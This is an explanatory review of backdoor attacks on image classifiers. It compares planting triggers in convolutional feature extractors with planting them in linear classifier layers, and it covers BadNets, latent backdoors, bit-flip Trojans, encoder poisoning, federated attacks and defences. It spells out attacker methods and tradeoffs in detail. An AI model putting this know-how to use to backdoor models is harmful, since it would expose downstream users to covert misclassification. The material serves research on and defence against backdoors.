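# Where to embed a neural-network backdoor: convolutional feature extractors or linear classifier layers

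## Feature extractors, classifier layers and how a backdoor uses both

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and can later switch on. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular pattern or change, called the trigger, the network assigns it to a target class that the attacker picked in advance. Much backdoor research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A typical image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor is a stack of convolutional layers that turns the picture into a list of numbers describing it. The classifier layers are one or more fully connected (linear) layers that turn those numbers into a score for each class.

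An attacker could alter either part, or both, and researchers disagree about which is the better place for a backdoor. Some favour the feature extractor, because people who download a trained network often keep that part and replace the rest. Others favour the classifier layers, because they are closest to the decision. Still others prefer to test the layers one by one, for instance by layer substitution, which swaps single layers between a clean and a backdoored copy of a network. Defenders can also use the answer to decide which layers to retrain or inspect.

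### One stop sign, two measurements

In the standard example of a backdoor, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find and classify American traffic signs. They put a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, on copies of stop-sign images, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.

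That percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), which *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) defines as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. In the traffic-sign experiment, clean accuracy averaged 89.3% over three classes, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose, but a customer who checked only the average would have had little reason to reject the network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

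### Where the feature extractor ends

In its simplest form an image classifier computes

z = Wφ(x) + b

where x is the image and φ(x) is the vector of features that the feature extractor computes from it. W is the head, a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class, the bias. The result z is the list of class scores, and the network picks the class with the highest one. Each score is just a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

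Residual networks, or ResNets, fit this formula exactly. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) followed the convolutional layers with an averaging step, which reduces each map of feature values to a single number, and then one fully connected layer. The averaging step has no parameters. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a replacement for stacks of fully connected layers, which tended to overfit.

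The older VGG networks fit the formula less well because they have three fully connected layers after the convolutions. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described them in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The first of these layers takes a 7 × 7 grid with 512 values at each position, or 25,088 numbers, and reduces them to 4,096. It combines information from the whole image and passes the result through a nonlinear function, so it still builds features. When Simonyan and Zisserman reused their network on other datasets, they removed only the last layer and used the 4,096 outputs of the layer before it as "image features". For the formula to hold for a VGG network, φ has to include the first two classifier layers as well as the feature extractor.

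The share of parameters in the classifier layers varies widely between networks. In VGG-16, the three fully connected layers hold 123,642,856 of the 138,357,544 parameters, or 89%, according to the layer-by-layer counts in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016). The first of these layers alone holds 102,764,544. AlexNet, an earlier network, is similar, with 54.5 million of its 62.4 million parameters in two fully connected layers, according to *Tensor Contraction Layers for Parsimonious Deep Nets* (2017). In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the classifier head has only 5,130 parameters (512 features times ten classes, plus ten biases) out of about 11 million, or less than 0.05%, according to the layer table in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022).

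A backdoor "in the classifier" may therefore sit among five thousand parameters or more than a hundred million. The VGG figure also depends on image size. It applies to the version built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with inputs 224 pixels wide. Many backdoor experiments use CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. VGG's five pooling steps would shrink such an image to a single position, so the first fully connected layer would need only about 2.1 million parameters.

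Papers divide the feature extractor from the classifier at different points, depending on their method. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) counts the whole final block of fully connected layers as the head, and notes that SqueezeNet, a compact network, uses a convolution as its classifier. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) lets the feature extractor end at any internal layer the analyst chooses. The distinction between "convolutional" and "linear" layers is also partly a matter of naming, because a convolution is a linear operation that applies the same small set of weights at every position. Simonyan and Zisserman converted their fully connected layers into convolutional ones at test time without changing any weights. In practice, the feature extractor and classifier differ in their position in the network and in what later users do with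 them.

### What a trigger can do to the scores

Let x′ be the image x with the trigger added. Subtracting the clean scores from the triggered ones gives

z(x′) − z(x) = [Wφ(x′) + b] − [Wφ(x) + b] = W(φ(x′) − φ(x)).

The trigger changes the features by δ = φ(x′) − φ(x). If δ is zero, the trigger does not change the scores, whatever weights the attacker puts in the head.

A nonzero δ is still not enough. Suppose the clean image belongs to class j and the target class is t. The backdoor works when

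(w_t − w_j)·δ > (w_j − w_t)·φ(x) + (b_j − b_t),

where w_t and w_j are the rows of W for the two classes. The right-hand side is the lead that the correct class has over the target class on the clean image. The trigger has to overturn that lead, and the same must hold against every other class. If the head weights δ equally for all classes, the left-hand side is zero and nothing happens.

In a toy network with three features and two classes, the first feature measures how much the image resembles a stop sign, the second measures how much it resembles a speed-limit sign, and the third is spare. The head's score for the stop class is the first feature, and its score for the speed-limit class is the second feature plus w times the third. With no biases, a clean stop sign with features (4, 1, 0) scores 4 for stop and 1 for speed limit. The attacker now adds a yellow square.

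| Feature extractor | Head | Features with the square | Scores (stop, speed limit) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature responds to the square | w = 2.5 | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1) | stop |
| Third feature responds | w = 0 | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 1) | stop |
| Third feature responds | w = 2.5 | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 6) | speed limit |
| Square shifts the first two features | w = 0 | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 4) | speed limit |

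In the third row, the backdoor needs both a feature that responds to the square and a head that connects this feature to the target class. In the fourth row, the head is the same as in a clean network, and the backdoor is entirely in the feature extractor, which gives a stop sign with a square features like those of a speed-limit sign. No row has a backdoor in the head alone. An attacker who changes only the head can still succeed, but relies on a response that the extractor already has.

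Raising the target class's bias makes it easier for a trigger to change the prediction, but it doesn't help the network tell triggered images from clean ones. The bias b is the same with and without the trigger, so it cancels in the subtraction above. In the toy network, a bias of 2 for the speed-limit class lets the attacker use any w above 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the clean stop sign still wins by 4 to 3. A bias of 4 makes the network classify every such stop sign as a speed-limit sign, even without the trigger. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, do count the difference in biases as part of the backdoor's effect, and the target class had the largest bias in one of their backdoored ResNet-18 networks.

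Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, few with a clear meaning, and δ varies from image to image because φ is nonlinear. A high ASR requires δ to push towards the target class on most images.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) prove a version of the constraint for a single neuron, f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c, which has one nonlinear feature, u·x, alongside a linear term. The trigger adds a vector αv to the input, with strength α and direction v. If u is orthogonal to v, training gives the nonlinear feature a weight β of exactly zero, since the feature has the same distribution with and without the trigger. If u is frozen at a random direction, its expected squared overlap with the trigger is inversely proportional to the number of input dimensions. The attack can still work because the linear term also responds to the trigger. However,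 when the nonlinear feature does not help, reducing the number of poisoned examples a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong, compared with only about three times as strong when u adapts to the poisoned data.

It is less clear how much this carries over to a pretrained feature extractor. A random direction in pixel space will probably miss any given trigger, whereas an extractor trained on a million photographs responds to edges, colours and most visible patches. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that depends on this response. The attack changes only fully connected layers, so it works only if the attacker finds triggers that move the unmodified extractor's output strongly enough in the right direction. The experiments found such triggers for three image datasets, but the paper leaves open whether they exist for language and speech. Some contrary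 evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text and, in the versions tested, uses a transformer in place of convolutions. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports an ASR of nearly 100% when the attacker trains more than the last six layers, and a weaker backdoor with fewer. The paper attributes the weaker result partly to deep features changing too little.

### Who gets to choose a layer

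In data poisoning, the most familiar kind of backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training set but never touches the weights, and so can influence where the backdoor ends up only indirectly. Yu and colleagues write out how training changes the head. Each time the network trains on a triggered image with the target label, the update adds a multiple of φ(x′) to w_t, the target class's row in the head. The multiple is large while the network still gives that label a low probability. At the same time, the error signal travels back through W into the feature extractor, where it pushes φ(x′) towards whatever the head already scores highly for the target class. The attacker can influence how much each part changes through the choice of trigger, but the architecture also matters. Among the backdoored networks that Yu and colleagues examined, the target class's weights in the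 last layer had grown markedly in some and hardly at all in others.

Someone who supplies a trained model has far more control than someone who only poisons training data. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data poisoning from outsourced training, in which the attacker runs the entire training process. Gu and colleagues assumed that such an attacker could alter the data, change the learning settings or set the weights by hand. A supplier can therefore freeze one part of the network and put the backdoor in the other. This opportunity is common. In the survey of practitioners in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of participants used third-party models and fine-tuned them, while 24.3% used no third-party models. The supplier does not control the retraining that follows,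 but backdoors can survive it.

An attacker may also edit the weights of a finished model, either in a stored file or in the memory of a running machine. This is called parameter poisoning, the counterpart of data poisoning, and in principle the attacker can choose any layer. In practice, Yu and colleagues note, attacks that flip individual bits in memory tend to target the last few layers. An attacker who edits only the head has to work with the δ that the existing extractor provides.

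The remaining case is federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, says that a malicious client can poison its local data or manipulate the model directly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) considers direct manipulation much more powerful, because it gives the client direct influence over the joint model. The client can submit any values for each layer, but the server combines them with those from other clients.

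### What happens to the weights afterwards

Most attackers eventually lose control of the network, and the backdoor then has to survive changes that others make to the network. A backdoor's persistence is how much of its attack success rate (ASR) remains after further clean training or rounds of averaging.

Head-only training freezes the feature extractor and trains the classifier layers on new data. In a VGG-style network, this means training all the fully connected layers, not just the last one. Gu and colleagues modelled a user who adapts a network from American to Swedish traffic signs this way, retraining three fully connected layers from scratch and leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. Because the extractor does not change, a trigger alters its output in the same way as before, but the new classifier layers may or may not give that change any weight.

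Full fine-tuning continues training all layers on new data, so both the features and their weights can change. This takes more computation but can improve accuracy. When Simonyan and Zisserman adapted their network to predict an object's location in a picture, fine-tuning every layer gave an error of 33.1%, compared with 34.3% when they left the convolutional layers unchanged.

In each round of federated averaging, the server sends the current model to a number of clients, each client trains it on local data and returns the change in its weights, and the server adds the average of these changes to the model. The clients' data is usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), for example because their mix of classes differs. Averaging treats each weight separately, so if few clients submit a backdoor that needs both parts of the network, both changes shrink, and the trigger's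 effect depends on their product. In the third row of the table, suppose that one client out of ten submits both changes, a third feature that responds to the square with 2 and a head weight of 2.5, while the other nine leave those numbers at zero. If the feature's response scales with the submitted change, the averaged model has a response of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25, so the trigger adds 0.05 to the speed-limit score instead of 5. If the shared extractor already responded to the square and the client changed only the head, the trigger would add 0.5. This factor of ten between the two cases holds only for the toy network, because real extractors do not scale so simply and an attacker may take part in many rounds or submit enlarged changes.

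## The case for the feature extractor

People who reuse a pretrained image classifier rarely want its original classes. Someone who downloads a network trained on ImageNet may only need to distinguish five kinds of flower, so they replace the head with a new one that has five outputs and train it on flower photographs. Many users also freeze the earlier layers because they have too few images to retrain a large network. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, pointed out that tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer.

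The main argument for attacking the feature extractor is that anyone who builds a network on its frozen layers inherits the backdoor, even after discarding the original head and any backdoor in it. The argument also applies to federated systems whose clients share only the extractor, since a backdoor in one client's classifier layers would never reach the others. In terms of z = Wφ(x) + b, the new user replaces W and b but keeps φ. The attacker still controls δ, the change the trigger makes to the features, but no longer controls how the head weights it.

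An attacker can respond by giving the extractor features that react only to the trigger and hoping that the new head reacts to them. A more ambitious attacker makes triggered images produce the same features as images of the target class, as the yellow square did in the toy network when it turned (4, 1, 0) into (1, 4, 0). Any head that recognises the target class will then assign triggered images to that class too, whoever trained it.

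### From American to Swedish traffic signs

The transfer experiment by Gu and colleagues tests an extractor that only detects the trigger. A hypothetical user enlarged the last layer of the American network from three outputs to five, one for each class of Swedish sign, and retrained only the fully connected layers, using clean images.

The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of Swedish signs without the trigger, but only 61.6% of signs with it. A Swedish network built the same way from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the backdoored network and 2.5 in the clean one. The difference varied by class. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 46.7%, while the clean network's fell from 55.3% to 50.5%. On warning signs, the clean network's accuracy also dropped sharply, from 68.1% to 50.8%,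 which means the sticker itself caused much of the loss there.

Gu and colleagues also examined the last convolutional layer of a network for American signs, which they had trained to give triggered signs a random wrong label. Three groups of units became active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other units. The same groups responded to triggered Swedish signs. Because the American and Swedish networks had identical convolutional layers, this mainly shows that the units detect the trigger on signs that were not in their training data.

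The researchers then multiplied the weights leading into these units to make the units respond more strongly. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean signs. A factor of 100 reduced it to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean signs. A user who knew what accuracy an honest network could achieve might reject the network with the factor of 100.

All these figures measure lost accuracy rather than ASR. The attacker could make the Swedish network fail more often but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. When the new classifier layers are trained, each weight changes in proportion to the activation it multiplies. Clean Swedish signs leave the trigger units almost inactive, so the weights attached to those units stay close to their random starting values. When a trigger appears, the units therefore shift the class scores in directions the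 attacker did not choose.

Users had few ways to notice such a model when they downloaded it. In 2017 the most popular source of pretrained networks was the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 39 models. Gu and colleagues found 22 model descriptions there without a checksum, a short code for verifying that a file is the one its author published. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

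### A backdoor for a class the model does not list

Yao and colleagues designed a "latent backdoor" that lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives. In their example, the attacker starts with a face-recognition network that cannot recognise Elon Musk and prepares it so that any face with a certain tattoo produces internal features like those of Musk's face. The backdoor has no effect until a company adds Musk to the people its own system should recognise. The system's new classifier head then learns to associate those features with Musk, so it also labels anyone with the tattoo as Musk.

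To build such a backdoor, the attacker collects some images of the target class and temporarily trains the network to recognise it. The attacker then picks an internal layer and adjusts the weights up to that layer until triggered images produce nearly the same output there as real images of the target class. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer, which removes the target class from the model's outputs. Tests of the released model cannot find the misclassification, because the model has no label for the target class.

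Let h(x) be the output of the chosen layer and g everything that follows it, including any layers the user retrains. If x_t is a real image of the target class and x′ is a triggered image, the attacker has arranged that

h(x′) ≈ h(x_t), and therefore g(h(x′)) ≈ g(h(x_t)).

A user who trains g to recognise x_t will normally get the same answer for x′. The argument applies whatever the weights in g, provided the user leaves h unchanged.

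Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. They adapted a handwritten-digit network from the digits 0–4 to 5–9, a traffic-sign network from German to American signs, and a face-recognition network to new faces. The fourth task was a larger change, from recognizing faces to identifying people by their irises. The attacker had between 3 and 50 images of the target class, or only one in a harder version of the test.

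| Task | Earliest layer at which the attack worked well | ASR, several target images | ASR, one target image | Clean accuracy, backdoored (clean) source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | First fully connected | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| Traffic signs | Last convolutional | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
| Faces | First fully connected | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
| Irises | First fully connected | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

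The attack also worked when the attacker's images came from a different source than the user's. With five iris images cropped from headshots found online, it reached an ASR of 90.8% on a system trained on smartphone photographs of eight volunteers. In a test with politicians' faces, the ASR was 99.8% for a single target and about 60% when the attacker prepared the network for nine targets at once. Clean accuracy fell little or not at all in three of the four main tasks. In the face task, it was 5.6 points lower than with a clean source model, a noticeable loss, but a user who had only the backdoored model could not make that comparison.

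The second column weakens the case for convolutional layers in particular. In three of the four tasks, the attack needed at least one fully connected layer, and targeting an earlier layer greatly reduced the ASR. Yao and colleagues explain that early convolutional layers produce too many values, about 25,000 in the face network, for the attacker's optimisation to converge with the data and computing power they had. The attack also adjusts the convolutional weights, but a user who retrained all the fully connected layers, as in the Swedish experiment, would have changed the layer on which the match depends in the digit, face and iris tasks.

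Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face task. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a model's behaviour, produced a pattern quite unlike the real trigger. Fine-Pruning removes units that contribute little on clean images and then retrains the network. It began to lower the ASR after removing a quarter of the units, but clean accuracy ended below 11.5%. Blurring every input brought the ASR under 20% only once clean accuracy had dropped below 65%.

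Training more layers was the defence that worked. The attacker had tied the trigger to layer 14 of 16, and the attack success rate fell to 0% once the user's training reached any earlier layer. Clean accuracy also declined as the user trained more layers on the same small dataset. Yao and colleagues concluded that this defence may reduce accuracy for people who rely on pretrained models, since they rarely have enough data to train a whole network without overfitting.

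### Targets chosen after release

Other attacks also rely on frozen layers but differ in what the attacker has to know. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who knows exactly which first layers the user will copy and freeze, and who can work this out from a few queries to the finished system if necessary. The attack targets units that clean images rarely activate, because ordinary retraining hardly changes their weights. Before any defence, the altered models had an ASR of at least 91.3% on face images, brain scans and heart recordings, and lost at most 3.1% of their clean accuracy.

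Wang and colleagues also compared altering the extractor alone with altering the extractor and the classifier together. At one small size of weight change, the extractor-only version reached an ASR above 80%, compared with just over 40% when both were altered. This apparent support for the feature extractor is hard to interpret because the paper labels the extractor-only version "full" tuning in one place and "partial" tuning in another, and because its retraining procedure adjusts layers between the selected units and the output, which can include classifier layers.

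*Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest demonstration of a backdoor in convolutional layers. The researchers kept the original fully connected layers fixed while planting the backdoor, so only the convolutional layers changed. The attacker does not have to choose a target class in advance. A separate network turns any picture the attacker supplies into a small patch, and the backdoored extractor responds to the patch roughly as it would to the whole picture. If the user's system recognises guinea pigs, the attacker can target that class after the system is already in use by supplying a picture of a guinea pig.

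This flexibility lowers the success rate. Without any retraining, the patches produced the intended label, one of a thousand, in 50.27% of cases for VGG-16, 37.55% for ResNet-50 and 31.04% for MobileNet-V2, a compact network. Ji and colleagues note that the backdoor can hardly succeed more often than the network recognises the attacker's picture, which for VGG-16 was 72.38% of the time. They attribute VGG-16's higher success rate to its size. That explanation is doubtful, because 89% of its parameters are in the fully connected layers, which the attack did not change, and the remaining 14.7 million are fewer than ResNet-50 has in its convolutional layers.

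When Ji and colleagues replaced the classifier in VGG-16 and trained a new one on five kinds of flower, the attack success rate was 38.15%. The same patches fooled a clean network only 3.14% of the time, and the two networks had almost identical accuracy on clean inputs, at 91.56% and 91.70%. The backdoor therefore survived the change of task, although it worked far less often than a latent backdoor aimed at a known class.

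Ji and colleagues then trained the convolutional layers together with the new classifier on the flower photographs. Clean accuracy rose to 95.24%, and the attack success rate halved to 18.20%. The gain in accuracy matters to users as much as the surviving backdoor, and it runs against Yao and colleagues' expectation that full fine-tuning will hurt users with little data. More aggressive training removed the backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy.

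### Encoders released without a classifier

An attacker who supplies only a feature extractor must put the backdoor there, because users add their own classifier. Self-supervised learning trains such extractors, usually called encoders, on images without class labels, and one encoder may serve many different tasks.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of the attack. The attacker poisons the unlabelled training images or alters the weights so that the encoder treats clean images normally but places the features of any triggered image among those of a chosen class. This applies the idea h(x′) ≈ h(x_t) to the encoder's final output. BadEncoder (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2022) is an early and well-known attack on encoders of this kind.

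Researchers have begun to design defences for users who receive an encoder and know nothing about its training. Chen and colleagues compare the encoder's output with that of trusted encoders on the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of manipulation. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gradually masks an image and checks whether the encoder's outputs split into more than one cluster, as they tend to do when the mask covers a trigger. It needs no retraining and also works on encoders with transformer layers instead of convolutions. Both defences inspect features rather than class scores, so they can work before the user has trained a classifier.

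### When the user trains every layer

Most of these attacks depend on the user freezing the right layers. The attacker can encourage this, since suppliers of pretrained models often recommend which layers to freeze. Freezing more layers than necessary does not harm the attack. In the face and iris tasks, a latent backdoor at layer 14 still had an ASR of 100% when the user froze 15 layers. The attack is at risk if the user ignores the advice and trains every layer.

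Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested older attacks under these conditions. They fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes. The latent backdoor had an ASR of about 2%. Hibernated Backdoor, a 2022 attack designed to become active during fine-tuning, reached 12%, and a 2025 attack first developed for language models reached 22%. These results agree with Yao and colleagues' own findings on the latent backdoor and show that freezing was essential to that attack.

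The new attack by Jin and colleagues had an attack success rate (ASR) of 87% after the same fine-tuning. It differs from the latent backdoor in what the encoder learns before release. The attacker gathers images similar to those the user is likely to have, and trains the encoder on the user's expected task and the backdoor together. The attacker also chooses a trigger that works on several simulated versions of the fine-tuned network. A final round of training suppresses the backdoor in the released model, and the user's clean fine-tuning brings it back.

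Jin and colleagues argue that the backdoor is hard to erase by fine-tuning because it shares features with the legitimate task. To test this, they compared versions of the encoder that had similar backdoors but had learned the legitimate task to different degrees. Versions with higher clean accuracy before release tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. Learning the task was not enough on its own, since Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% clean accuracy before release, yet its ASR stayed low after fine-tuning. The type of trigger also mattered, as fixed patterns worked well before fine-tuning but largely stopped working after it.

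Removing little-used units from the released encoder before fine-tuning lowered the final ASR from 87% to 60%. A detector built for CLIP identified all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the ASR to about 2%. The attack is therefore a counterexample to the objection that full fine-tuning always destroys a backdoor in the features. It doesn't show that the feature extractor is the best place for one, because Jin and colleagues compared it only with other attacks on pretrained encoders.

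### When the target class is missing

The other assumption is that the user's task includes the class the attacker prepared for. A latent backdoor aimed at Musk is useless against a system that never learns to recognise him. Yao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare for several likely targets, such as the candidates in an election, but their ASR declined as the number of targets grew. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the target later, but their ASR was much lower.

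Jin and colleagues solved the problem of full fine-tuning, but their attacker still has to anticipate both the kind of task and the meaning of the target class. In one experiment, the attacker used RESISC images with "parking lot" as the target, and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, a different collection of aerial photographs that also includes parking lots. The attack success rate was 94% for ResNet-50 but lower for two transformer-based encoders, CLIP (61%) and DINOv2 (56%).

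Some ASR figures in such tests overstate the attacker's success because they count images that already belong to the target class. Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to the target only once the trigger is present. The difference is large when there are few classes. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with or without a tumour, the latent backdoor on ResNet-50 had an ASR of 57% but a flip rate of 2%. The new attack's flip rate was 72% on Camelyon17 and 87% on the parking-lot task.

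The backdoor can fail to transfer even between datasets with the same class names. Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, where the new attack had a flip rate of 45%. They then fine-tuned the encoder on MNIST, which contains the same ten digits, handwritten. The network classified 99.39% of clean digits correctly, but the flip rate fell to 0.04%.

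## The case for the classifier layers

An attacker who changes the classifier layers of a finished network doesn't have to guess which classes later users will add, as one who plants a backdoor in a pretrained feature extractor does, because the network already has a score for every class it can return. Changing the target class's row of weights in the final layer alters only that class's score, and no later layer can weaken the effect.

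The classifier head can be a tiny part of the network, as in a ResNet-18. In some systems, the classifier layers are the only part an attacker can reach. For example, some federated systems freeze a shared extractor and let clients train only the layers that follow it.

These advantages last only as long as the network keeps its classifier layers, and users who adapt a network to a new task usually replace them. The attack also needs a trigger that already changes the extractor's output. How easily an attacker can meet this condition depends mostly on how they choose the trigger.

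### A few bits in the last layer

The most efficient attacks on the head change a network after training, while it is in a computer's memory. *TBT* (2019) introduced one called Targeted Bit Trojan, which flips a few of the bits that store the last layer. The attacker first finds the features with the most influence on the target class and designs a trigger that drives them to large values. The attacker then searches for a small set of bits to flip, aiming to make the network assign triggered images to the target class while keeping about the same accuracy on other images.

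Flipping 84 of the 88 million bits in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was enough to make it classify 92% of triggered test images as the target class. The network has about 11 million parameters, stored at eight bits each. The classifier head takes up about 41,000 of those bits, and the attack flips roughly one in 500 of them.

OneFlip, an attack presented at USENIX Security 2025, needs to flip only one bit. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, in which some bits set the order of magnitude, so flipping one of those bits can turn a small weight into a very large one.

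Targeted Bit Trojan requires far more access than data poisoning. The attacker must be able to change chosen bits on the machine that runs the network, and must know the weights well enough to calculate how each one affects the output. But the attacker needs no role in training and can start from a clean network. The attacker also designs the trigger for that particular extractor, so the extractor is very likely to respond to it.

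### Poisoned data and a frozen extractor

An attacker who can only poison training data usually has neither advantage. If the user freezes a clean extractor, only the classifier layers can learn to connect the trigger to the target class.

In the master's thesis *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing*, Coduri (2025) tested this on brain scans. The networks had to distinguish three kinds of tumour from scans with no tumour. Coduri added a small white square to 571 of the 5,712 training images (10%) and labelled those images "no tumour". Coduri then fine-tuned two pretrained networks, VGG-16 and the much smaller MobileNetV2, on the poisoned data, once with all layers trainable and once with only the classifier layers trainable.

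| Network and training | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy after poisoning (without poisoning) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, full fine-tuning | 134 million | 80.17% (97.99%) | 99.89% |
| VGG-16, head-only training | 120 million | 89.24% (94.54%) | 9.27% |
| MobileNetV2, full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 97.10% (99.16%) | 98.90% |
| MobileNetV2, head-only training | 5,100 | 78.57% (81.42%) | 30.68% |

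The ASR figures exclude scans that really showed no tumour, but they include mistakes that the networks would have made without the square. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many. After head-only training, VGG-16 labelled 84 of the 906 triggered tumour scans "no tumour", but adding the square to all 1,311 test scans reduced its correct answers by only 40. MobileNetV2 labelled 278 of the triggered tumour scans "no tumour", and the square reduced its correct answers by 80.

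The trigger may therefore account for only about half of VGG-16's ASR and less than a third of MobileNetV2's. This estimate is imprecise because a scan can move from one wrong label to another without changing accuracy. It also compares each poisoned network with itself, when the proper baseline is a network trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered scans. Still, the backdoor's effect after head-only training is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

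Coduri attributes the difference to full fine-tuning letting early convolutional filters become trigger detectors, while the classifier alone lacks the capacity to recognise the trigger. The first claim is plausible, but the second fits poorly with the parameter counts, since VGG-16 had 120 million trainable parameters in its classifier layers and still had a lower ASR than MobileNetV2, which had about 5,100. More likely, the frozen extractors barely responded to the trigger, a square of 16 pixels, so the classifier layers received little information about it.

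With head-only training, more poisoning raised the ASR but lowered clean accuracy. An ASR above 80% required poisoning 60% of the training data, by which point clean accuracy had dropped to about 50% for both networks. No learning rate tested gave both high accuracy and a high ASR. Under full fine-tuning, accuracy and ASR both remained high even at much higher poisoning rates.

In the most extreme case, a federated version of the experiment, four clients each poisoned 90% of their data and trained only the classifier layers. The ASR reached 100%, but clean accuracy fell to 30.9%. A network that labelled every scan "no tumour" would have exactly the same accuracy, since 405 of the 1,311 test scans had none. The network had stopped finding tumours, with or without the square, so a high ASR in this setting can be a sign of a broken classifier rather than a working backdoor.

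Coduri recommends head-only training as a protection when the pretrained network is trustworthy but the new data may not be. However, freezing the extractor lowered accuracy even without poisoning, by almost 18 percentage points for MobileNetV2 and about 3.5 for VGG-16.

### Unfreezing AlexNet

In an earlier study, *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at which layers must change for poisoned data to plant a backdoor. They compared triggers of different sizes, colours and positions on four pretrained networks, and poisoned no more than 2% of the training images. When they trained only AlexNet's last layer, the attack success rate (ASR) was nearly 0%.

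They then unfroze AlexNet step by step, from the output back towards the input. On both handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10, the backdoor began to work once all three fully connected layers were trainable, with the convolutional layers still frozen. This supports targeting the classifier layers as a group, but not the head alone, because the first two fully connected layers can build a new feature out of a weak response to the trigger, while the head can only reweight the features it receives.

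Even with all three layers trainable, AlexNet's ASR stayed low in most tests, although a large trigger raised it as high as 80% on MNIST. It is also hard to tell how much of the later success came from the classifier layers alone, because Abad and colleagues describe AlexNet's extractor as frozen in one passage and at least partly trainable in others. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, they report unfreezing some convolutional layers to make the backdoor more effective, which cut clean accuracy from about 46% to about 22%.

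The results for the other three networks seem at first to contradict Coduri. ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet all reached a high ASR in some tests, even with almost everything except the last layer frozen. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, for example, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to over 90% when the trigger grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width.

However, the researchers had also left these networks' batch-normalisation layers trainable. These layers sit between the convolutions and rescale the values in each channel, so training them can strengthen an extractor's response to a trigger without changing any convolutional weights. AlexNet has no such layers, so it was the only one of the four networks whose extractor was completely frozen when the researchers trained the last layer. This may explain its resistance. Abad and colleagues suggest that the resistance may come from dropout, which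 randomly switches off units during training, but say they are not certain.

The choice of trigger strongly affected the ASR throughout, and the trigger's size mattered more than the share of poisoned images. Poisoning more images helps the model learn to connect the trigger with the target class, but does little to make a nearly frozen extractor respond more strongly to it. Two subtler triggers, which slightly alter the whole image instead of adding a patch, reached maximum ASRs of 90% and 59%, compared with 99% for a patch under the same conditions.

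### Triggers made of familiar features

An attacker who cannot train the feature extractor to detect a trigger can instead design the trigger to suit the extractor. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) does this in federated transfer learning, where a server trains a feature extractor on public data and freezes it. Clients then train only the classifier layers on their private data, so a malicious client cannot change the extractor.

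The "focused" trigger hides evidence for the correct class by covering the part of the image the network relies on most with features of the target class that the extractor already recognises. The attacker can design this trigger because every client receives the extractor and has access to the public data.

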